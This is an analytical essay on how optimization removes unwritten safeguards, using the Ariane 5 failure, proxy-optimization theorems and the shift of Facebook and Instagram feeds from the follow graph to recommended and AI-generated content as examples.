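# How optimization removes safeguards nobody wrote down: the follow graph in social media feeds and similar cases in machine learning

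## What an implicit safety constraint is and how optimization removes one

An implicit safety constraint is a feature of a system that keeps some harm low but exists for another reason and appears in no list of safety requirements. Engineers, companies and training algorithms change systems to increase some quantity, called the objective, such as speed, profit, time spent on an app, or the reward in a machine-learning experiment. A change that serves the objective can remove such a feature, and if nobody measures the harm it was limiting, every measured quantity may improve while the harm grows. Possible examples include the very large-scale move of social media feeds from accounts a user follows to recommended strangers, and smaller cases in machine learning. The pattern is older than social media or machine learning, and one rocket accident shows it in unusual detail.

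### The loss of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed an independent inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. In its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the board found that the failure began when a number became too large for the space a program had reserved for it.

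Two identical units, called inertial reference systems, measured the rocket's attitude and movement and sent the results to the main computer, which steered the engine nozzles. Their software came almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. One routine aligned the measuring platform before launch. As part of this, it computed a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity the platform senses, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value went over that limit and the conversion raised an error. The specification required the processor to shut down after any error. The backup unit shut down first. The active unit, running the same code, shut down about 0.05 seconds later and transmitted a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer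 swung the nozzles to their extreme position to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke the rocket apart.

Years earlier, the developers had analyzed this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly because the project capped the processor's workload at 80%, and partly because they reasoned that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was sound for Ariane 4. The routine ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off, and on that rocket's flight path the horizontal bias could not get near the limit in that time. Ariane 5 accelerated harder and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

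The project missed several chances to notice the problem. The partners agreed to leave the Ariane 5 flight path out of the specification for the inertial reference system, so the supplier had no requirement to test against it. In 1992 the project decided to simulate the complete flight with software models of the two units instead of the real ones. The alignment routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff. On earlier Arianes it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, which a launch team had needed once, in 1989. The new programme kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

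The safeguard was the Ariane 4 flight path. Nobody designed it to keep a value within the range of a 16-bit integer, but it did so on every flight. That protection ended when the programme built a rocket that flew differently.

### Three tests for an implicit constraint

The definition comes down to three tests:

1. The feature holds a harm down. If someone takes it away and leaves everything else as it was, the harm rises.
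2. The feature exists for another reason, such as cost, habit, physics or the limits of older equipment.
3. No objective, test or requirement mentions the harm.

The Ariane 4 flight path passes this test. After the accident, engineers reran the software with the real trajectory data and reproduced the whole chain of events, so the board could show the causal link directly. Few other systems can be rerun so accurately. For most, the claim that a feature was limiting a harm is counterfactual, and it needs evidence beyond the fact that the feature disappeared and harm followed.

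A constraint can stay implicit even if someone on the project once knew about it. Somebody on the Ariane project had considered the horizontal bias and judged it safe. But the board found no direct reference to a justification in the source code, and it concluded that the volume of documentation had unintentionally hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The people who designed the new trajectory could have done their job well and never come across the assumption.

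The same software also contained four explicit safeguards, the protections on the four guarded variables. Anyone reading the code could see that they were there to prevent an error, so a programmer who deleted one to save processor time would have been accepting a known risk to gain speed. People do switch off safeguards knowingly, and organizations handle this by deciding who may approve it and on what grounds. With an implicit constraint, there is no such decision to approve or refuse, because the person who removes it is deciding about something else, in this case how fast a rocket should accelerate.

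An implicit constraint can also become explicit. The board recommended that the programme include trajectory data in its specifications and test requirements, and review all flight software to identify the "implicit assumptions made by the code" about its input values. With these changes, a faster trajectory would conflict with a written requirement.

### A model with a growing set of options

In the general case, let F be the feasible set, meaning all the options that the system's structure lets the optimizer choose from. The optimizer picks the option x in F with the highest value of the objective, U(x). Each option also produces some amount of harm, h(x), which does not appear in U. Suppose that h(x) is at or below a tolerable level c for every x in F. Then any option the optimizer picks will be tolerable, even though U ignores harm.

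Now a change enlarges F to F′, which contains all the old options and some new ones, while the objective U stays the same. If x* is the best option in F and x′ is the best in F′, then U(x′) cannot be lower than U(x*), because x* is still available. The number that people watch therefore rises or stays the same, but the harm can go above c. If it does, x′ must be one of the new options, because all the old ones kept the harm within that limit.

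In this example, a delivery firm's software chooses the daily plan that maximizes parcels per shift. The firm's old vans, bought because they were cheap, have small engines and cannot hold motorway speed. The firm then buys more powerful vans. The figures are invented, and the tolerable level c is one serious crash per million kilometres.

| Plan | Parcels per shift, U | Serious crashes per million km, h | Old vans (F) | New vans (F′) |
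|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Side streets only | 90 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| B. Side streets and ring road | 100 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| C. Ring road, early start | 104 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| D. Motorway one way, early start | 112 | 0.9 | no | yes |
| E. Motorway both ways, longer shifts on the road | 118 | 3.5 | no | yes |

With the old vans, the software chooses plan C, with 104 parcels and 0.8 crashes. With the new ones, it chooses plan E, which increases parcels by 13% and more than quadruples crashes. A manager who audits the software will find that it works correctly and has the same objective as before. The old vans' weak engines had kept crashes down as a safety rule would, and replacing the vans removed that unwritten safeguard.

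If the firm had written the limit of one crash per million kilometres into the software, it would have ended up with plan D once it had the new vans. Plan D is better than anything the old vans could do, and it stays within the limit. The weak engines were a crude safeguard that ruled out a good plan along with a bad one. So losing an implicit constraint is not a reason to bring back the old system, provided that someone can state what the old system was preventing.

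An option can also be missing from F because a search is too slow to find it or because it costs too much to be worth trying. In the model, a faster search or a lower price enlarges F just as a stronger engine does.

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that constraints such as existing technology and social structure tend to affect an outcome more than any optimizing done within them. One of their examples is medicine, where regulation and the state of the science influence a doctor's practice more than the doctor's own decisions do. They offer examples but no measurements, so this is only a plausible generalization. If it holds, it would explain why a team can examine an objective carefully and still be surprised by the outcome.

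### What happens to variables that the objective leaves out

In the model, harm may rise when the feasible set grows. How likely that is depends on whether the best new options tend to be harmful, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gave a general argument in *Of myths and moonshine* that they often will be. If a system optimizes a function of n variables and its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining, unconstrained variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

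The word "unconstrained" matters because a variable that the objective ignores can do no damage while something else keeps it within a safe range, as the Ariane 4 trajectory did with the horizontal bias.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the intuition into theorems. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, and a person's true utility is continuous and rises with each one. Resources are finite, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is continuous and also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. A machine receives a proxy utility that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and it moves the world step by step through possible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

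Their first result is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Suppose a missing attribute were above its floor. Lowering it slightly would free resources that the machine could use to raise an attribute the proxy does count. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

The main theorem gives the condition under which ending at the floor can be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that, for every level of true utility u, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least u to the person is compact. This means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for any u, any incomplete proxy and any missing attribute, optimizing the proxy drives true utility down to u or lower if the attribute's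 floor is low enough. Since u can be as low as one likes, the possible loss has no limit.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best allocation gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 to each of those two and nothing to diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation of the example, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls as the proxy keeps rising.

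Another result in the same paper bears more directly on implicit constraints. If the machine has to leave every missing attribute at its starting value, and the proxy is the true utility with those attributes frozen, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this as a remedy that designers might try to build, but they admit that it is hard to build because the list of attributes to hold fixed is long and partly unknown. An implicit safety constraint provides part of this remedy by accident. It holds one missing attribute roughly fixed, and while it does, the people running the system are right to trust their incomplete objective. Once the constraint is gone, the theorems about loss apply to that same objective.

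The philosopher Sven Neth shows the theorem's limits with small examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In one, a world has two good things, happiness x and beauty y, each with a floor of zero. True utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. The compactness condition holds. Optimizing the proxy drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25. That is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, and so a true utility of 6, but a gain for one that started with 2 of each, and so a true utility of 4. In the second world, the floor kept beauty from falling far enough to outweigh the gain in happiness. The theorem guarantees harm only where floors are low, and it doesn't establish whether they are low in any real case.

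Sacrificing the missing attribute can also be the right choice. If the cost limit is x + y ≤ 5 and true utility is x + 2y, maximizing a proxy that counts only y puts everything into y, and so does maximizing true utility. The compactness condition therefore does not guarantee failure unless the floors are low. It also misses some failures, because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, and Neth shows that proxies can fail under those functions too.

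Neth proposes a condition that is easier to check against a real system: some attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its floor, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. If this condition holds, fully optimizing the proxy must leave things worse than they are now. Neth connects this with Chesterton's fence, the advice to find out why a thing is there before removing it. The condition is more useful than compactness for judging a planned change because it compares the outcome with the system as it stands today.

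All these results describe where optimization ends, but not how fast it gets there. They also assume that the missing attribute competes with the objective for the same resources. If a harm is unrelated to the objective, optimization doesn't tend to increase it, and removing the safeguard against it may have little effect. The theorems therefore give reason to suspect that removing a particular safeguard will increase harm, but confirming this takes evidence about the system in question.

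### Privacy and the cost of looking

Lawyers and accident researchers had described much of this before machine learning made it topical. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, the legal scholar Harry Surden (2007) observed that a good deal of privacy has always depended on the difficulty of intruding rather than on law. Surden calls this kind of barrier a latent structural constraint, a by-product of the current state of technology that makes some conduct too difficult to carry out widely. A fence, by contrast, is an explicit structural constraint, because somebody put it up to keep people out.

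Court records are Surden's main example. A typical case can produce hundreds or thousands of documents, some of them hundreds of pages long, that include Social Security numbers and financial details. The records were public, but a stranger who wanted those details had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through them by hand. Hardly anyone did this on a large scale. When courts put searchable documents on public websites, they removed the protection that this effort had provided, although no legislature had repealed a privacy law.

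Surden's analysis adds two points to the model of a growing feasible set. First, protection can drop abruptly when a structural barrier goes. A law discourages an act by threatening a penalty, and people can break it a little or a lot, but a structural barrier tends to block an act almost completely while it stands and to do nothing once it is gone. Second, the absence of a rule is poor evidence that anyone decided an interest was not worth protecting, because lawmakers have little reason to discuss an unwanted act while some mechanism keeps it rare. Engineers reading an old specification could likewise mistake the absence of a requirement for a judgment that none was needed.

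Surden also proposed anticipating such losses by listing what a new technology makes easier, then asking which unwanted acts the earlier difficulty had been holding back. He tested this on radio-frequency identification, which uses small tags on goods that answer a reader by radio. The tags make it easier to identify objects through a barrier, so the contents of a closed briefcase become less private. They can also give each can of soda its own number, where a barcode gives every can of that kind the same one, so a discarded can might be traced to its buyer. The technology was still spreading when Surden wrote, and he argues from examples of what could happen, without measuring how much privacy people lost. He also leaves open the policy question of whether each of these interests deserves protection. Calling something an implicit *safety* constraint assumes that the interest does.

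### Drift under cost pressure

In Surden's cases, a new technology arrives from outside and removes a barrier. Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes how organizations wear away their own safeguards with no new technology and no single decision. Rasmussen argues that work instructions always leave people some freedom in how they do a job, within limits set by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push away from economic failure, and staff look for ways to save effort. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen likens to the random movement of molecules in a gas. The two steady pressures turn these variations into a migration toward the limit of safe operation.

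Layers of defence can make the migration harder to see. If a plant has several safeguards against the same accident, breaching one has no visible effect, and people learn to expect none. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Extra equipment from the shipyard, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had reduced the ship's stability, while a transfer between harbours, time pressure and the crew's working patterns had changed the docking procedure. Separate departments and companies made these choices at different times, each trying to save money or time, and none could see how much margin the others had used.

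In the terms of the earlier model, harm here depends on several choices at once. The options that are safe for the people who dock the ship depend on what the people who load it have done. A feature that looks redundant can become the last thing preventing an accident without itself changing. The migration involves explicit safeguards as well as implicit ones, so Rasmussen's account is broader than the definition above.

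Its evidence comes largely from accident investigations, including the inquiries into Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, in which investigators looked back already knowing the outcome. This sample leaves out organizations that faced the same pressures and kept their margins, so it cannot show how often cost pressure leads to an accident. The evidence does give good reason to think that these accidents were more than coincidences of unrelated errors.

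Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would help much, since people adapt to a wider margin and use it up. Safety campaigns help, but only while someone keeps running them. He recommended identifying the edge of safe operation explicitly and making it visible to the people who work near it, because running close to a known edge may be safer than relying on a large margin that shrinks unpredictably.

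## What the follow graph did in a feed and how it was removed

In the early 2010s, people who opened Facebook or Instagram saw mainly posts from friends and accounts they followed. The follow graph, or social graph, is the network of who has friended or followed whom, and it determined which posts could appear in a feed. Both apps now show mostly short videos by strangers, chosen by software that predicts what will hold each viewer's attention. Billions of people use these apps, so if the follow graph was an implicit safety constraint, this was a very large case of optimization removing a safeguard. Whether it was a safeguard depends partly on what it did in the feed and why companies put it there.

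### How a post reaches a screen

In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes three ways a post can spread. In the subscription model, it goes to the people who follow its author. In the network model, those people can also pass it on to their own followers. In the algorithmic model, software shows it to whoever seems likely to respond, and follows play no part. Platforms mix the three, but over two decades they have moved from subscriptions to networks and then toward algorithms. Facebook and Twitter, for example, had no reshare button at first.

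A feed built on the follow graph works in four steps. First, the system gathers a candidate pool of recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts those accounts have reshared. Second, it predicts how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or keep watching each post, usually from how similar users responded to similar posts. Third, it ranks the posts by predicted engagement, with adjustments such as a limit on how many come from one author. Fourth, some viewers reshare posts, which then enter their followers' candidate pools.

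Engagement here means any score based only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. Companies may care more about whether users are satisfied and come back next year, but as Narayanan points out, nobody has a good way to connect that to the choice of one post at one moment. Engagement, by contrast, gives the system feedback on every post it shows.

A recommendation feed follows nearly the same steps but starts from a different pool of posts. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, the system gathers some of the public content on Facebook, reads signals about the user's past behavior, makes predictions and ranks the results. The predictions include how long the user will look at a post and whether they will share it or take a screenshot.

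No system can carefully score every public post for every user, so platforms first use a fast step called candidate generation to cut them to a few hundred. The slower ranking model scores only those. It may therefore score about as many posts for a recommendation feed as for a follow-based feed, but in the recommendation feed, candidate generation has already selected those posts from an enormous number of others.

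A video can also spread on TikTok without anyone following its creator or passing it on. In *And You Will Know Us by the Company We Keep*, the technology writer Eugene Wei describes how the app first shows a new video to a test audience of a few hundred people. If they show no interest, the video more or less disappears. If they are interested, an algorithm looks for other users whose tastes it fits.

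The objective U from the earlier model can stay the same through this change. A team can keep the prediction model, the engagement score and the ranking rule while enlarging the feasible set from the posts of a few hundred accounts to most of what the public has uploaded.

### What the follow graph limited

The follow graph had at least four effects that could have kept harm down:

- It kept the candidate pool small. The most engaging post a system could show was the best of what a person's contacts had posted or reshared that day.
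- It made wide spread depend on a chain of people. To reach a million strangers, a post needed many separate users to decide that their own followers should see it.
- It tied posts to known senders. Viewers usually knew something about whoever had written or reshared a post, and the sender had to face them afterwards. Wei calls followers an "implied audience" and argues that people choose what to post with that audience in mind.
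- It kept strangers apart. Someone with no connection to a user could rarely appear in that user's feed, and the user's own posts rarely appeared in the stranger's.

These limits varied between apps. A Facebook friendship needs the agreement of both people, while anyone could follow a public account on Twitter, so the barrier between strangers was always lower there. Resharing had already weakened this barrier on both apps. The follow graph also caused problems. Wei traces Facebook's loss of users to the point when people's networks had grown to include everyone in their lives, including relatives and colleagues, so that a post meant for one group reached all of them. The graph also didn't keep out bullies whom the victim already knew.

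In Wei's account, designers used the follow graph as a rough guide to people's interests, because if you follow someone, you probably want to see some of what they post. Nobody seems to have chosen it for protection. It was a poor guide, because a reader may like a writer's views on computers but not on baseball, and because people feel awkward about unfollowing someone they might run into. But a feed built this way was empty until a new user followed somebody, so companies pushed hard to expand the graph. They asked for access to phone contacts, suggested friends and tracked whether each newcomer had followed a minimum number of accounts.

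People do not usually treat a safety barrier like that, and the follow graph meets the second test for an implicit constraint, that the feature exists for another reason. Wei, however, writes as an observer of the industry and has no design documents showing what the engineers discussed. The third test, that no requirement mentions the harm, is harder for outsiders to check because companies keep most of their requirements private. Checking the first test, that harm rises when the feature is removed, requires measurements, but two simple calculations show what would have to be true for harm to rise.

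### Choosing from a hundred posts or a million

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from any platform. Every post has a score for predicted engagement, E, and another for harm, H. Both scores are in standard deviations from the average post, and we assume they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. A post with engagement e then has an expected harm of ρe.

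If the feed shows the most engaging of n random posts, the expected harm of that post is ρ × m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Posts in the pool, n | Expected engagement of the top post, m(n) | Expected harm if ρ = 0.3 | Expected harm if ρ = 0 | Expected harm if ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 0 | −1.16 |
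| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 0 | −1.46 |

A correlation of 0.3 is weak enough that someone comparing posts one at a time might not notice it, and engagement would explain only 9% of the variation in harm. Yet choosing the most engaging post from a million instead of a hundred nearly doubles its expected harm. The chance of severe harm grows faster. About 0.13% of all posts are more than three standard deviations above the average for harm. The chance that the most engaging post is one of them is roughly 1% in a pool of a hundred and 5% in a pool of a million.

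The difference grows when people read more than one post. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure Narayanan cites to show how much ranking matters. In this model, the top 30 posts out of 100 have an average harm of about 0.34, because a small pool soon runs short of highly engaging posts. The top 30 out of a million average about 1.27.

The effect of a larger pool depends on the sign of ρ. If engagement and harm are unrelated, the size of the pool makes no difference. If people tend to scroll past harmful posts and the system learns this, ρ is negative and a larger pool protects them. The correlation could also be positive for one kind of harm and negative for another, or differ from one user to the next.

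The calculation also treats both pools as random samples of the same posts. Friends' posts may be milder than the average public post, or more hurtful because they come from people the reader knows. The straight-line relationship may also fail at the extremes, where most of the posts selected from a large pool lie.

### Spread that needs sharers and spread that does not

The second example, also illustrative, shows how far one post travels. Suppose 200 followers see it, one viewer in 50 reshares it, and each reshare brings 40 new viewers. On average, each viewer leads to R = 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8 new ones. The first 200 viewers are followed by 160 more, then 128, then about 102, until the chain dies out. The expected total is 200 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 1,000 viewers. In this kind of spread, which mathematicians call a branching process, the chain always ends if R is below 1 but can continue until no new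 viewers are left if R is above 1.

A recommendation feed shows the same post to 200 strangers and, as long as engagement stays above some threshold, shows it to ten times as many in each following round. After four rounds, 222,200 people have seen it. This total does not depend on R. If people keep watching, the post reaches that many even if nobody reshares it, whereas in the follow-based feed it would stop at 200.

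The gap is widest for posts that people watch but would not pass on. Watching is private, while resharing puts a person's name on a post in front of people they know. People might watch a video of a stranger's humiliation to the end but be embarrassed to forward it. They might also finish a patient plumbing tutorial but not forward it, because few of them have friends who need one. A recommendation feed spreads both videos much further than resharing does. But reliance on sharers restrained only some harmful posts. A false rumor that people are eager to forward can have an R above 1, and the follow graph then carries it far and fast.

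Most posts on real networks die out. Narayanan cites a study of Twitter in which fewer than one tweet in 100,000 got 1,000 retweets. He also simulated what happens when a platform makes users less likely to see a post that appears in their feeds. A 10% cut barely changed the post's reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold and confined it to the author's immediate network. A threshold at R = 1 would explain this result. If R starts at 1.15, a 10% cut lowers it to about 1.04 and a 20% cut lowers it to 0.92.

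A platform that recommends posts can control them more directly, by leaving them out of the pool it recommends from. Meta states that Facebook's pool excludes content that breaks its Community Standards or its separate Recommendation Guidelines. Explicit safeguards like these took over part of whatever job the follow graph had been doing. They cover only harms that someone has thought to list and that the company can detect, whereas the follow graph held back posts without anyone having to recognize them as harmful.

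### From TikTok to the "discovery engine"

The fullest public account of how the change happened comes from an antitrust case in the US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, argued that Meta held a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family. Meta replied that its apps were no longer mainly for that and competed with TikTok and YouTube. After a trial of more than six weeks, the court agreed with Meta. To decide the question, it had to establish what people see in these apps, and it relied largely on Meta's internal documents and testimony from executives.

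TikTok reached the United States in 2018. Its main screen, the For You page, shows videos based on predicted interest instead of friendship, and accounts for more than 70% of the time people spend on TikTok. Meta responded by adding short videos called Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021. Meta calls posts from accounts that a user has friended or followed "connected content" and everything else, including all Reels, "unconnected content".

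On 27 April 2022, Tom Alison, the head of the Facebook app, described its new direction in a memo to employees, which Internal Tech Emails' *Facebook vs. TikTok* reproduces in full. Alison wrote that Facebook had historically helped people connect with friends, groups and pages, and then ranked updates from those connections. Posts from outside those connections reached the feed when a connection reshared them, and the company kept most of its other recommendations in separate places such as its video section. Facebook would now become a "discovery engine" that found interesting content whether or not it came from a connection. Alison's first two priorities were to make Reels succeed and to build better recommendation technology.

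Alison called choosing from billions of posts "a different problem" from ranking a user's connections, meaning that it was technically harder. Until companies solved it, the difficulty of searching kept most strangers' posts out of the posts a feed could choose from. Better recommendation software removed that limit just as effectively as a product decision could have.

In the memo, Alison asked whether the change would dilute Facebook's focus on connecting people, and answered that shared interests often lead to friendships. Alison also wanted the technology to make "responsible recommendations" and listed safety among the company's continuing work. The memo doesn't discuss what limiting the feed to connections might have been preventing. That is weak evidence of an oversight, because companies don't normally put safety analyses in strategy memos.

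By January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. Over the previous two years, those shares had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and more than a third on Instagram, while the share of time spent on Reels had more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. In the main feeds, original posts from friends made up less than 15% of what Facebook users saw and 5% of what Instagram users saw.

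These figures somewhat overstate the decline of the follow graph, because posts from a musician or newspaper that a user follows count as connected content but don't come from a friend. The follow graph is still a useful source of data about a user's interests, but because it no longer limits which posts can enter the pool, it can't act as a constraint.

That boundary moved in several steps. Resharing came first, then recommendations in separate sections, then Reels, then recommended posts throughout the feed. Narayanan notes that user complaints forced Instagram to undo some of its changes. The history looks more like the gradual migration Rasmussen described than a single change such as the launch of a new rocket.

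### What Meta's experiments measured

Meta tested the effect of Reels by withholding it from a minority of Instagram users, called a holdout, and comparing their use of the app with everyone else's. According to the evidence before the US District Court for the District of Columbia, users with Reels spent about 48% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that nothing else in his 17 years at the company had changed time spent on the app by anywhere near that much. A similar experiment on Facebook gave similar results.

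The holdout is strong evidence that Reels increased use, because it had a control group, but it is weaker evidence about the follow graph. Reels added strangers' posts, but also a new video format and new places to watch, including its own tab. To separate these effects, Meta would have needed a third group that got short videos only from accounts they followed. The opinion describes no such group, so it doesn't show how much of the 48% came from adding strangers' posts.

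In another experiment, Facebook raised the amount of friends' content by 20% in some users' feeds and cut it by 20% in others'. Time spent on Facebook hardly changed in either group. The court took this as a sign that users did not much want more posts from friends. But if friends' posts made up 15% of a feed, a 20% increase would raise their share only to 18%. The experiment tested only small changes to the mix, so its results don't establish what would happen in a feed without posts from strangers.

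The court reports only time spent for the friend-content test. For the Instagram holdout, it reports time spent, how often people opened the app and whether they stopped using it. None of these outcomes measures harm, such as how many distressing videos people saw or how many hostile messages they received from strangers. Meta may have measured harm as well, but the case was about competition, so neither side had much reason to present safety results. The opinion does show which numbers Meta's executives counted as success, and all of them could improve while an unmeasured harm grew.

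Meta also surveyed users on whether they thought the apps cared about them and were good for the world, and on how satisfied they were. The scores fell over the years, and the Commission argued that this proved the apps had become worse. The court was not persuaded, because scores had risen when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced plans to give away much of his personal fortune, and they differed widely between countries where the apps were identical. Scores that respond so strongly to the news cannot show whether the change of feed did any damage.

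### Fewer posts from friends

The court gave Meta's design choices a smaller role in its explanation of the change. It found six causes. As smartphones became nearly universal, people began to keep up with friends in group chats. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video. AI became good enough to find videos that suit each person. Friend lists went stale as people lost touch with the friends on them. TikTok competed for users' time, and social norms turned against posting in public.

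On this account, friends' posts disappeared mostly because friends stopped writing them. An internal Instagram presentation said that the ranking algorithm was unlikely to have caused the decline and that the company was running out of friends' posts to show. Another Meta document said that it was almost impossible to increase the number of these posts in feeds. Users said in surveys that they wanted more from their friends, but they spent their time on Reels, and the court gave more weight to their behavior. It did not believe that people would prefer the apps of ten years earlier, and one witness testified that Meta would "just be crushed" if it offered them today.

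This is good evidence against the idea that Meta hid a plentiful supply of friends' posts. It also means that the alternative to today's feed is a follow-based feed in a world where close friends share their photographs in private chats, not the feed of 2012, which was full of those photographs. Such a feed would have been emptier than the 2012 one, and many users might have left for TikTok, whose feed never depended on the follow graph. If so, keeping the old boundary might have protected relatively few people.

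However, the court found that the change in norms was partly a result of the other five changes and then reinforced them. People may post less when they expect their holiday pictures to compete with the best videos in the world. If so, the new feed caused some of the shortage.

The court's explanation also does not establish what the follow graph had been doing. The Ariane programme had sound reasons for building a faster rocket, but those reasons had no bearing on whether the old flight path was keeping a number small. The evidence on preferences is similarly limited. A 48% rise in time spent shows that people choose the new feed in large numbers, but ranking systems are built to increase engagement, so they should increase time spent whether or not harm rises too. Determining whether harm rose requires separate evidence on what people saw and how it affected them.

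### AI-generated posts as a third source

Zuckerberg has described the next expansion of the pool in several calls with investors. In autumn 2024, as quoted in 404 Media's *Zuckerberg*, he said that feeds had started with friends and then added creators whom users might not follow, and that Meta would add "a whole new category of content" made or assembled by AI. A year later, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he called the first two stages the "two eras" of social media and pointed to Vibes, a product for making and watching AI-generated content that Meta had launched that September. By Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the company had new image and video models, and he spoke of a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content".

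In the first worked example, the expected harm of the top post rises more and more slowly as the pool grows. With ρ at 0.3, it rises only from 1.46 for a million random posts to about 1.8 for a billion. But that example assumes that posts exist before the system chooses among them. If software can make a post to suit one viewer, it does not have to rely on chance, and the example's limit on how engaging a post can be no longer applies. A personalized video also has no sender whom the viewer might know and no author who has to face an audience.

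Counts of AI-generated posts are still rough. In *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026), the detection company GPTZero reports that its tool flagged as AI-generated over 18% of 43 million social media posts scanned since mid-July 2026, and 42% of those on LinkedIn. These figures depend on the accuracy of the company's own detector and on which posts it scanned. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, examined 10,742 TikTok videos and judged 59% of what new accounts saw to be AI-generated junk, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts. A new account has no follows and almost no viewing history, so the study is weak evidence of what established users see, but it gives some idea of what a feed may contain before follows or viewing history can shape it.

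Posts now reach strangers sooner. On the July 2026 call, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that over half of the recommended content in Instagram's feed was less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier, and that the largest ranking models could now identify promising Reels as soon as they were created. A new post used to go first to people who knew its author, and their reaction helped determine whether anyone else saw it. A model's prediction can now replace that reaction. The same technology may also strengthen the explicit safeguards. Li said that a language model now analyzes every public Reel and feed post on Instagram, and that Meta can use the results to enforce its content rules as well as to rank posts.

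Meta tightened one of those rules on 2 December 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that Instagram and Facebook now require labels on realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. If Meta detects an unlabeled post, it limits the post's reach until the creator adds a label or wins a review, and it will stop recommending accounts that repeatedly break the rule to new audiences. An account that loses access to strangers in this way depends more on the followers it already has. For these accounts, Meta has turned part of the follow graph's old limit into a written safety rule, although the rule applies only when Meta can recognize AI-generated content.

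## Whether harm rose when feeds opened to strangers

The follow graph counts as a safeguard only if removing it increases some harm. One kind of harm can rise while others fall or stay the same. For example, a teenager whose feed opens to strangers might get crueler comments, see less gossip about classmates and sleep as badly as before. The evidence ranges in quality from leaked company research on comments to randomized experiments on political posts.

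### Hostile comments on Reels

In March 2026 the BBC reported on dozens of internal documents it had obtained from Matt Motyl, a senior researcher at Meta until 2023. According to the BBC's article, which the news site MyJoyOnline republished in full, one paper showed that bullying and harassment were 75% more prevalent in comments on Reels than in comments on posts in the main Instagram feed. Hate speech was 19% more prevalent, and violence and incitement 7% more.

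Meta denied the whistleblowers' claims, saying that it had strict policies, had invested heavily in safety for a decade, and did not deliberately amplify harmful content for money. That reply is mostly about Meta's intentions, and the comparison could be accurate even if nobody at the company wanted the result.

The article gives percentage increases but no base rates. A 75% increase would mean 3 more bullying comments in every 10,000 on Reels if the main feed had 4, but 300 more if the main feed had 400.

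Reels differed from the main feed in other ways besides the presence of strangers. Videos with a person's face, body and voice may attract more personal remarks than photographs of meals. Reels may also have had different viewers and commenters than feed posts. Motyl said that Meta launched Reels in 2020 without sufficient safeguards, so its systems for catching hostile comments may have worked less well there. Another former employee told the BBC that Meta assigned 700 staff to expand Reels but refused its safety teams' requests for two child-protection specialists and ten people to work on elections.

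If immature moderation caused the gap, it should shrink as moderation improves, whereas a gap caused by strangers should persist. A single comparison cannot show which explanation is right. A better test would compare the comments that an author's followers and non-followers leave on the same video, because the format, author and moderation would be the same for both groups.

Bullying had by far the largest gap. This fits the idea that people hold back when they have to face their audience afterwards, since someone who mocks a stranger's appearance will not meet that person at school the next day. But weak moderation could produce the same pattern, because bullying often depends on context and so may be harder for software to detect than a threat or a slur.

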